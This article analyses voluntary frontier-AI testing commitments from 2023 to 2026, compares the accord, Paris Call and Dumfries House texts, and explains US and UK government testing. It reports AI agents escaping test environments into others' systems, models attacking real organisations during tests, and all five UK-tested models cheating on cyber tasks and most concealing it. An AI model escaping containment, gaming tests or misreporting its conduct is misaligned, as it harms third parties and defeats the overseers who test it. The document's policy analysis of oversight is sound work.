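# Voluntary commitments to test frontier AI models: what companies promise, who checks, and who takes part

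## What are voluntary testing commitments, and where did they come from?

Voluntary testing commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their most capable models for dangers, usually with some outside help. No law requires these promises, and breaking one carries no penalty of its own. Seven American companies made the first of them at the White House in July 2023. More followed at summits in Britain in November 2023 and South Korea in May 2024. Three new texts appeared in under ten weeks in late 2026: an accord at the White House, a declaration in Paris, and a set of principles launched at Buckingham Palace.

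### What a test is, and who runs it

The commitments cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. As more capable models are released, a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A dangerous-capability test might examine whether a model could help a hacker. Testers might put the model in a sealed-off computer environment with a program that contains a security flaw, and count how often it finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it. A behaviour test might give the same model a routine office task, such as compiling a report, that requires a file protected by a password the model has not been given. The testers then watch whether the model stops and reports the obstacle or looks for the password. Testers need both kinds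 of result because a model can be very good at hacking and still stop at the password.

If a model writes an exploit during a capability test, it clearly has the skill, but if it fails, it may lack the skill or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Companies know this, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluation group, lists an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate the model as one common element. Another is a timetable for testing during training, before deployment and after it.

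Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before a company releases it to customers or the public, when the company can still fix or withhold it. But harm can begin before release, while the developer is training the model, testing it or, as often happens, using it internally. Companies took little account of this risk in their 2023 promises, and by 2026 it had become hard to ignore.

External evaluators test the model, while external auditors check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring works, and whether anybody acted on the alarms. Some evaluators are private organisations and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, long known as CAISI. In practice, the two roles are easily confused. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,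 2026), the 2026 White House accord calls for an independent "auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable.

### Why governments ask for promises

A government needs access to a new model to find out whether it is dangerous, and the developer controls that access. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised to treat the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) as core intellectual property and to limit access to staff whose jobs require it. This is sensible protection against theft, but it also means that outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates or a law compels it to.

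Developers also employ many of the people who know how to run the tests, and they see the results first. President Trump made a similar point when he presented the 2026 accord, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. He used this to argue that companies should police themselves, though that conclusion does not necessarily follow. The British government had considered much the same difficulty in 2023 and concluded that the state should build its own testing body.

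Legislation also takes time. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the administration's 2023 commitments "an important bridge to government action". The administration was then preparing an executive order and seeking bipartisan legislation. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

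Three years later Congress had still not agreed on a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. He quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was hard to reach. State legislatures have acted instead, though mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decision-making.

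Slowness is only part of the explanation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that on the day of the signing his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In 2023 the White House asked for promises while it worked on rules, but in 2026 it asked for them largely in place of rules. The accord's signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Critics doubt that promises are enough in the meantime. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks.

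### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records their promise to carry out internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

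The longer text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has eight commitments, and testing comes first. The companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers play the part of an attacker or a malicious user and try to make the model do harm. They agreed to give significant attention, where relevant, to these matters:

- whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
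- whether it helps people find and exploit security flaws
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

They also promised to publish a report with each significant new model the commitments covered, describing the safety evaluations they had run. They could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing those results would be irresponsible.

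This list of risks has held up well, but the commitments had weaknesses. Each company would design its own testing, which would include independent experts, and no outside body would decide whether the testing was enough. The fact sheet's heading was about ensuring that products are safe before the public gets them, but under it the companies promised to test their products, without stating what they would do if a test went badly.

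The scope was also narrower than the announcement suggested. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the July promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The September version instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one. Suppose a company's best model scores 70 on some overall measure of capability, and its new one scores 80. The company would have promised to test the new model under the September wording, but not under the July wording if a rival's model already scored 90. Few of the eight newcomers were competing to build the most powerful model in the world, so most of them would have promised almost nothing under the July wording.

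### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out an agreement on testing reached on the second day. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the agreement, along with nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind, which was listed separately), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

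They agreed that governments and developers should work together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests, but governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their own countries. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving it to companies alone to determine whether their models were safe.

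Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Its first task was to build an evaluation process in time for the models due in 2024. This gave companies a public body to which they could submit models for testing, which the White House commitments had not provided.

The agreement committed companies less firmly than a list of signatures would have. The document is the chair's statement of what a session concluded, and it contains no deadline and no promise by a named company to hand over a named model. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to pre-deployment testing, far fewer than attended. It also cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access.

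### Seoul, May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, are the most detailed of the early promises. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies. Nine of them also joined the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

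The Seoul text filled the largest gap in the 2023 promises, which was what a company should do after a bad test result. In outline, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A hypothetical framework might set its threshold at giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A model that gave such help in testing would then stay unreleased until the company's safeguards reliably prevented it.

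The Seoul commitments go further than a promise to test, because they tie the test to a decision. They also give outsiders a document to hold a company to. But each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody else has to approve the thresholds. The commitments are even weaker on outside testing. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company could therefore comply without using any external evaluator, as long as it disclosed that.

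The definition of frontier AI changed again at Seoul, to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The imaginary model that scored 80 against an industry best of 90 would again be excluded, but a model that equalled the best, which the July 2023 wording had excluded, would now be included.

### The 2026 initiatives

- September: King Charles III convenes AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles.
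- 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.
- 9 November: governments and companies sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on common evaluation methods, accountability and incident alerts.
- 3 December: the White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports.
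- 4 December: the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes policy discussions, publishes the ten Dumfries House Principles.

Sources differ on how many governments and companies signed in Paris. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported six countries and ten companies a day after the signing. It is unclear whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles at all. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to participants from companies who contributed to the text, whereas some press reports describe the companies as signatories.

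Incidents during testing may explain why so many commitments came in one season. During 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by operating software) had got out of their test environments and into other people's systems. Anthropic reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. Mascellino directly links these disclosures to a clause in the White House accord under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Duball traces the whole safety push to the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and adds that some developers were themselves calling for a slower pace.

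These incidents happened during testing, before any release decision. Companies had treated this stage as safe when they made their 2023 promises. The newer texts reflect the risk before release. The White House accord covers monitoring during training as well as deployment, and in Paris developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models "including during training and internal use".

The incidents are closely linked to the White House accord but explain the other two initiatives less well. The Paris Call also grew out of older diplomacy, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) shows that its signatories counted the Seoul commitments among their groundwork. The Dumfries House Principles have the loosest connection to the incidents. They refer to "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026),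 but they deal as much with work, education and the environment, and Ditchley had been holding discussions on AI for a decade.

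## What does a company promise when it signs?

The three texts of late 2026 differ in how much a company has to do. Their names give little indication of this, since an accord, a call or a set of principles could contain anything from detailed duties to a list of hopes. Comparing the texts on the same five points is more useful: who must act, on which models, by when, what evidence they must produce, and what happens if they fail.

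A promise can answer all five in a few lines. For example, a company could promise that from 1 March it will have an outside laboratory test whether each new model can write working exploits, publish the laboratory's report on release day, and hold back any model that succeeds on more than one task in ten. An outsider could see whether the company had published the report and compare the score with the limit. Real commitments are rarely this exact, although the Seoul commitments of 2024 came close in places, such as by setting a deadline for each company to publish its safety framework.

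| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Governments, researchers and developers, with some promises for developers alone | Nobody in particular; companies and governments can judge their own choices by the principles |
| On which models? | Frontier models, with no definition in the four main clauses | Frontier models, with no definition | AI in general |
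| By when? | No date in the four main clauses; the White House set the first deadlines in December | No date | No date reported |
| What evidence? | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks; non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | None reported |
| What follows failure? | The company fixes the problem | Nothing specific, though developers must have a way to shut models down | Nothing reported |

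### The White House accord

The accord is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording. The signatories start from the belief that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then commit to four layers of controls and audits:

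1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) during training and deployment. The risks named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
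3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent in training tries to log in to a server outside its test environment. The first layer is the company's monitoring software, which should raise an alarm. The internal team checks whether the alarm went off in time and whether engineers closed the gap. The outside auditor later examines a sample of such alarms and reaches its own view. The board committee reads both accounts and presses the managers if the gap is still open.

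The four layers suit this kind of fault well, but they help less when the monitoring works and reveals a serious risk. Suppose it shows that a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon. The controls have worked, the auditor can confirm this, and the board committee receives an accurate report. The committee must see that the company fixes any issues, but the layers don't specify whether a dangerous capability counts as an issue, or whether the company must hold the model back in the meantime. The Seoul commitments did cover this case, by requiring a company to hold back a model whose risks it could not reduce enough. Five of the accord's six company signatories, all except Nvidia, were on the original Seoul list, so they had already made such a promise, and the accord adds nothing to it.

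The four layers also contain no explicit promise to test a model before release. A company can hardly monitor a model's capabilities during training without testing it, but it decides when and how thoroughly to test. Staff may use the model for their own work between training and release, and it is unclear whether this counts as deployment.

The words "as intended" are also a problem, because the company that designs a control decides what it is intended to do. Suppose a company sets its monitoring software to read one in every thousand actions that its agents take. An auditor who found the software doing so would have to conclude that it was operating as intended, even though it would miss almost everything. Under the clause, the auditor checks whether the controls match the company's design, but nobody has to assess whether the design is any good.

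The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish any findings, name its auditor or inform the government. The accord is therefore weaker on disclosure than the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies promised public reports on their safety evaluations. It is stronger on internal organisation because it requires a separate checking team and a board committee, which the 2023 commitments did not.

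The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but the four layers do not define that term. This matters most for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips but also releases its own models. If any of those models counts as frontier, Nvidia needs all four layers; otherwise, its promise currently requires almost nothing of it.

The promise about hacking is the easiest to check. It covers a model's behavior, while the others cover a company's procedures, and the owner of a hacked system may discover the intrusion without the developer's help. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed before the signing would probably have broken this promise. But no developer can be certain that its model will never hack a system, so a single incident would not show that the company had been careless.

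Under the accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, as Mascellino reports, and they committed to the four layers whether or not the measures become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms less generously: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The Paris Call

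The Paris Call is broader than the accord, and governments signed it too. Its three main commitments concern a common framework for evaluating models, accountability, and sharing information about incidents. It also covers a wider range of risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with models that act more autonomously, pursue goals their developers did not intend or escape human control.

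The strength of a promise in the Call depends heavily on its verb. In the text that the Dutch government published, developers "commit" to some things, "acknowledge" others and "recognize the importance" of still others. They commit without qualification to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. But they only acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights to stop it refusing harmful requests, so a company can keep its word without doing anything about that danger.

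Developers commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The Call does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer will decide. The reference to existing practices may matter even more. A developer that now gives outside testers three days with a nearly finished model could argue that this is its existing practice, and one that uses no outside testers could argue that it has no arrangement to be consistent with.

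In the sentence just before this one, the signatories together make a stronger commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation. This commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate", but it covers only standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised. Where a country has none, a company has nothing to comply with. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but they are based in the United States, whose government did not sign and where Congress has not agreed on a federal AI law. For them, the weaker sentence on outside testing is likely to matter more for now.

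The promise of shutdown mechanisms is firmer. Developers must be able to stop their models, and the duty explicitly covers training and internal use, which the accord leaves partly in doubt. The duty is limited to operations "within their control", which is sensible because a developer cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) running on somebody else's computer. The promise therefore offers least protection once a developer has released the weights, as some signatories, such as Mistral AI, do.

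In the third commitment, on incidents, governments, researchers and developers declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The details are more tentative. The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, of sharing timely information about serious ones, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". An alert system needs at least a definition of a serious incident, a recipient and a deadline. If one company's agents broke into another's servers, the signatories have yet to agree on whether that would be serious enough to report. The developer might tell the other company, its own government or both, and "timely" could mean two hours or two weeks.

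Of the three texts, the Call has the strongest terms on public evidence. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results. If they do both, outsiders could compare companies' results, which is hard when each company chooses its own tests and reporting format. But the Call has no rule for deciding which findings are sensitive, and companies will be tempted to label their worst results sensitive.

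The Call sets no deadlines for any of this, and no common risk limits. A common limit would be a level of danger that no signatory may exceed, such as a set amount of help that a model could give a novice in making a weapon. Without one, two companies could get the same alarming test result, and both would keep to the Call even if one released its model and the other withheld it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the declaration lacks teeth. In a post that Stanciuc quotes, President Macron announced commitments "from everyone", including better evaluation of the most advanced models' risks "in an independent and public way". The text commits signatories to less than that, since independent evaluation depends on what is appropriate and publication covers only what is not sensitive.

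Even the wording differs slightly between published versions. The Élysée and the Dutch government list "verification" among the matters on which the signatories wanted urgent results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The Canadian page also describes the statement as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which helps to explain why the published lists of signatories differ. The omission makes little practical difference, because the word belongs to the introduction and none of the later commitments assigns anyone to verify them.

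### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten principles are much broader than either of the other texts. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings, which are, lightly shortened:

- AI is essential to human progress.
- Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
- AI must serve people and the environment.
- Power brings responsibility and should be accountable.
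- Human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate".
- The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
- AI can and should create more fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity.
- AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

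Each principle comes with "practical implications", according to a Politico report that Thesis9 cites. The clearest one reported in the press, on accountability, is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. For example, if a hospital uses an AI system to decide who gets an operation and the system turns a patient down, the patient should be able to ask a doctor to review the case. This is a fairly good rule because it would be easy to check whether the hospital allows such appeals. But it mostly binds the hospital, and the company that built the model could satisfy it without doing any testing.

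The headings on prudence and safe design bear more directly on testing. Prudence could mean finishing one set of safety tests before training a larger model, or merely thinking carefully before training it. "By design" normally means that developers build a quality in from the start instead of adding it after something goes wrong. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, suggested what this would require in his statement to the Ditchley Foundation. He called for clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, for testing and monitoring as systems change, and for the means to intervene when things go wrong. Supporting the principles does not commit a company to these suggestions for putting them into practice.

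The principles have a reasonable purpose, but they add very little to what a company has promised about testing its models. The Ditchley Foundation offers them as values and limits by which people can judge their choices. It states that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", so it would be unfair to fault them for failing as regulation. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, told Reuters that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and people's relationship with technology (*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

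### Signing, drafting and welcoming

Press reports disagree about whether companies promised anything at Dumfries House. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from the Ghanaian news site The New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to the ten principles. Thesis9 goes further, calling companies "signatories" that have "put their names to" the text.

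The organisers use different language. The Ditchley Foundation refers to people who "contributed to the development of the Principles", some of whom came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) conveys thanks from the King's Foundation, the charity based at Dumfries House, to those who attended the summit and contributed. Neither mentions a signature. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays an AI Weekly report that no company formally signed and that royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support".

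The last of these is second-hand, but it fits what the organisers said, and an organiser with signatures from the world's leading AI companies would have good reason to publish them. The companies are best described as contributors. Some also support the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said "we welcome" them.

What others can later ask of a company depends on whether it signed a text, helped draft it or welcomed it. A company that signs a text, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the Paris Call, adopts it as its own promise, and critics can quote that promise back to it. A company whose staff helped draft a text has influenced the wording but may have argued against some of the result. King Charles acknowledged that the drafting involved robust debate and some disagreement, Thesis9 reports. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred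 AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the talks as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who objected to what. A company that welcomes a text has only expressed approval.

Suppose OpenAI later sold a system that made medical decisions with no way to appeal to a human. A critic could embarrass OpenAI by pointing out that it had welcomed a principle against this, but OpenAI could correctly answer that it had never promised to follow the principle. If OpenAI instead failed to disclose a known risk in a frontier model, the critic could quote a commitment that OpenAI's chief executive signed in Paris.

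Attending a meeting is an even weaker commitment. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Macron's phrase "commitments from everyone" blurs the difference between attending and signing, much as the word "signatories" does for Dumfries House.

### Rewriting one clause

The accord promises an outside audit in a 24-word clause that leaves much open. Companies must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

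A company could hire a small consultancy for two days. The consultants might check one monitoring system, find that it works as the company intended, and send the board committee a short memo. The company could then reasonably claim to have kept its promise. Outsiders would not know which consultancy it hired, which system the consultants checked or what they found, so they could not tell this company from one that had paid for a six-month investigation or one that had hired nobody.

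Here is a version that an outsider could check, with the additions in bold. The dates and periods are only illustrations.

> **By 30 June 2027, and every year after that,** each company will partner with an independent external auditor **that does no other paid work for it**. The auditor will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection **for every model that matches or exceeds the company's previous best, including models in training or internal use,** are operating as **the company's published safety framework describes. Within 60 days the auditor will publish its name, what it examined, what it found and what the company declined to show it. If a control has failed, the company will suspend the model's use until the auditor confirms the repair.**

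The clause has grown to just over a hundred words. Because it sets a date, anyone can see that a company has broken its promise if no report has appeared by the end of August 2027. The description of the models stops a company from choosing its safest product for the audit. It compares them with the company's own previous best, as the September 2023 White House wording did, so nobody has to decide which company leads the industry. The ban on other paid work gives "independent" a meaning that outsiders could investigate, although the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year.

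The revised wording drops "or evaluator" because those words would let a company substitute a test of the model for a check of its controls, and a model can do well on a test while the alarms around it are broken. It also replaces "as intended" with a reference to a published document, which prevents a company from deciding after the audit what it had intended. In the earlier example, the company would have to state publicly that its software reads only one action in every thousand, and readers could judge whether that was enough.

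Companies would most resist the last two sentences, which supply the evidence and the consequence. A detailed report on a broken alarm could help an attacker, so a workable clause would let the auditor withhold technical details if it disclosed that it had done so. Suspending a widely used model over a minor fault would be excessive. A real agreement would probably grade faults by severity and reserve suspension for the worst, but defining those grades would make the clause even longer.

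Rewording the auditor clause cannot make a company's safety framework demanding. A company that lists only a few weak controls would pass its audit more easily than one that lists many strong ones, which gives companies a reason to promise less. To judge the controls, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish such standards, and if they produce a specific one, the clause could refer to it instead of each company's own framework.

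## What happens when a company gives a government its model to test?

Under the arrangements in the United States and Britain, a developer can refuse to let the government test an unreleased model, offer less access than the testers want, and release the model regardless of what they find. But the US government can pressure developers in other ways, and it did so in June 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an early version of the American process that month. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. At the officials' request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad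 news" because the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which the request had delayed by about twelve days.

### The agreement

CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. Meta still had no agreement in late June, when the White House was urging it to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

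The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what both parties intend to do but are not normally legally binding. CAISI's agreements let it evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Its pre-release tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A company may decline to sign, and one that has signed could probably still withhold a model from testing without breaking any law.

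Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI deleted its 5 May announcement after a few days because the White House thought it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The testing continued, according to two people familiar with CAISI's role cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do these things:

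1. ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

A developer does not have to ask about its model, hand it over or accept the government's suggestions about partners. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

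The order does not name CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the framework's design, and that role was added late, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). By the summer, the United States therefore had two overlapping routes. CAISI had the agreements with companies and covered several kinds of danger, while the new framework focused on hacking. Gold found officials divided over who should do the testing. Some wanted to route it through the NSA, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work.

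Britain also still depends on companies' consent, as it did under the Bletchley agreement. UK AISI has about three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, which has roughly 30 people, according to Gold. CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. But American companies build most frontier models, and a British institute has little power over them if they refuse.

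### What the testers receive, and for how long

A developer can give a government different levels of access to its model. The most limited is the interface its customers will use, with every safeguard switched on. The developer can also provide a version with reduced safeguards, so that the model attempts tasks it would normally refuse, or share internal documents, such as its own test results and records of how the model behaved during training.

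Reducing a model's safeguards can greatly change the result. Suppose testers give a model 50 hacking tasks. Through the customer interface, it refuses 45 and completes two of the other five. With its safeguards reduced, it attempts all 50 and completes 30. Testers who saw only the first result would learn that the safeguards mostly hold, but they would badly underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a patient attacker could do after getting around the refusals. A thorough evaluation needs both tests, because testers would learn nothing from the second alone about the product that customers will get. Internal documents help testers see whether the company's own staff got similar results.

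The order does not require any particular form of access. It makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure. Developers have good reason to want these because an unreleased model is valuable and a careless tester could leak it. But a developer could also cite them to refuse to share a version of the model without safeguards, or to object to the government publishing its findings.

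The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. BGR reports that a draft in May would have allowed up to 90, and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers five is still within the order's terms.

The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. A developer that planned to release a model to partners on 1 September and to everybody else on 1 October could give officials access from 2 August. The officials would have to finish the first tests by the end of August, although they could presumably keep testing in September if the developer agreed.

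Thirty days may still be too short. If three companies submitted models in the same month, CAISI could put about ten people on each, assuming its staff did nothing else. Those people would have to set up the model, adapt their tests to it, work out whether a failure was the model's or their own, and write up the result. An observer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) asked what the government proposed to do with 30 days' early access to a model. The order contains no details of any safety test.

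### The tests

Under the order, officials must develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework's tests are meant to measure these abilities before a model's wider release.

There are decent reasons to keep the test questions secret. Once a developer has seen them, it can train a model to do well or badly on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score no longer means much. Some tests also depend on secret information. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government could adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. These reasons are much weaker when applied to hiding which models the government wants to test. Gold reported that people inside the companies were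 still confused about that in August.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer, if they had one.

The UK government's AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the testers asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026).

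Suppose a task requires a model to break into a practice server and bring back a code stored there. A model that finds the code in the testers' answer file can return it without showing that it can break into anything. If the testers count only correct codes, they will overrate the model's skill. Asking the model how it got the code is little help if its answer leaves out the cheating, so the testers have to read through what it did. This takes time and requires a full record of the model's actions, which is something else a developer could decline to provide for an unreleased model. Five models is a small sample, but all five cheated, which makes it hard to treat cheating as one company's mistake.

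*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a second, more alarming British finding, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during UK AISI tests. Companies had already disclosed similar incidents in their own laboratories. The British cases show that moving a test to a public body does not solve the problem of containing the model. A developer could reasonably refuse to hand over a model with reduced safeguards until it had inspected where the testers would run it. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for such an attack. The White House accord's later clause on hacking does not cover a model running under a government's control.

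UK AISI could tell the developers about either finding. It had no power to delay a release because of them.

### After the tests

The American order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company might get a detailed account of every weakness, or it might hear only that its model is covered. It has no duty to reply or change anything. If testers found that a model could break into a company's network without help, the developer could, under the order, strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test, postpone the launch, or go ahead as planned.

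The framework mainly gives defenders a head start. The trusted partners get a covered model before the public does, and the order's stated aim is to improve the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a firm that makes control software for water companies could use the model to find flaws in its own code and repair them before attackers had the same tool. This helps even if the government's tests find nothing new and the developer later releases the model unchanged. The limited release of GPT-5.6 followed roughly this pattern, although officials had not yet finished the framework.

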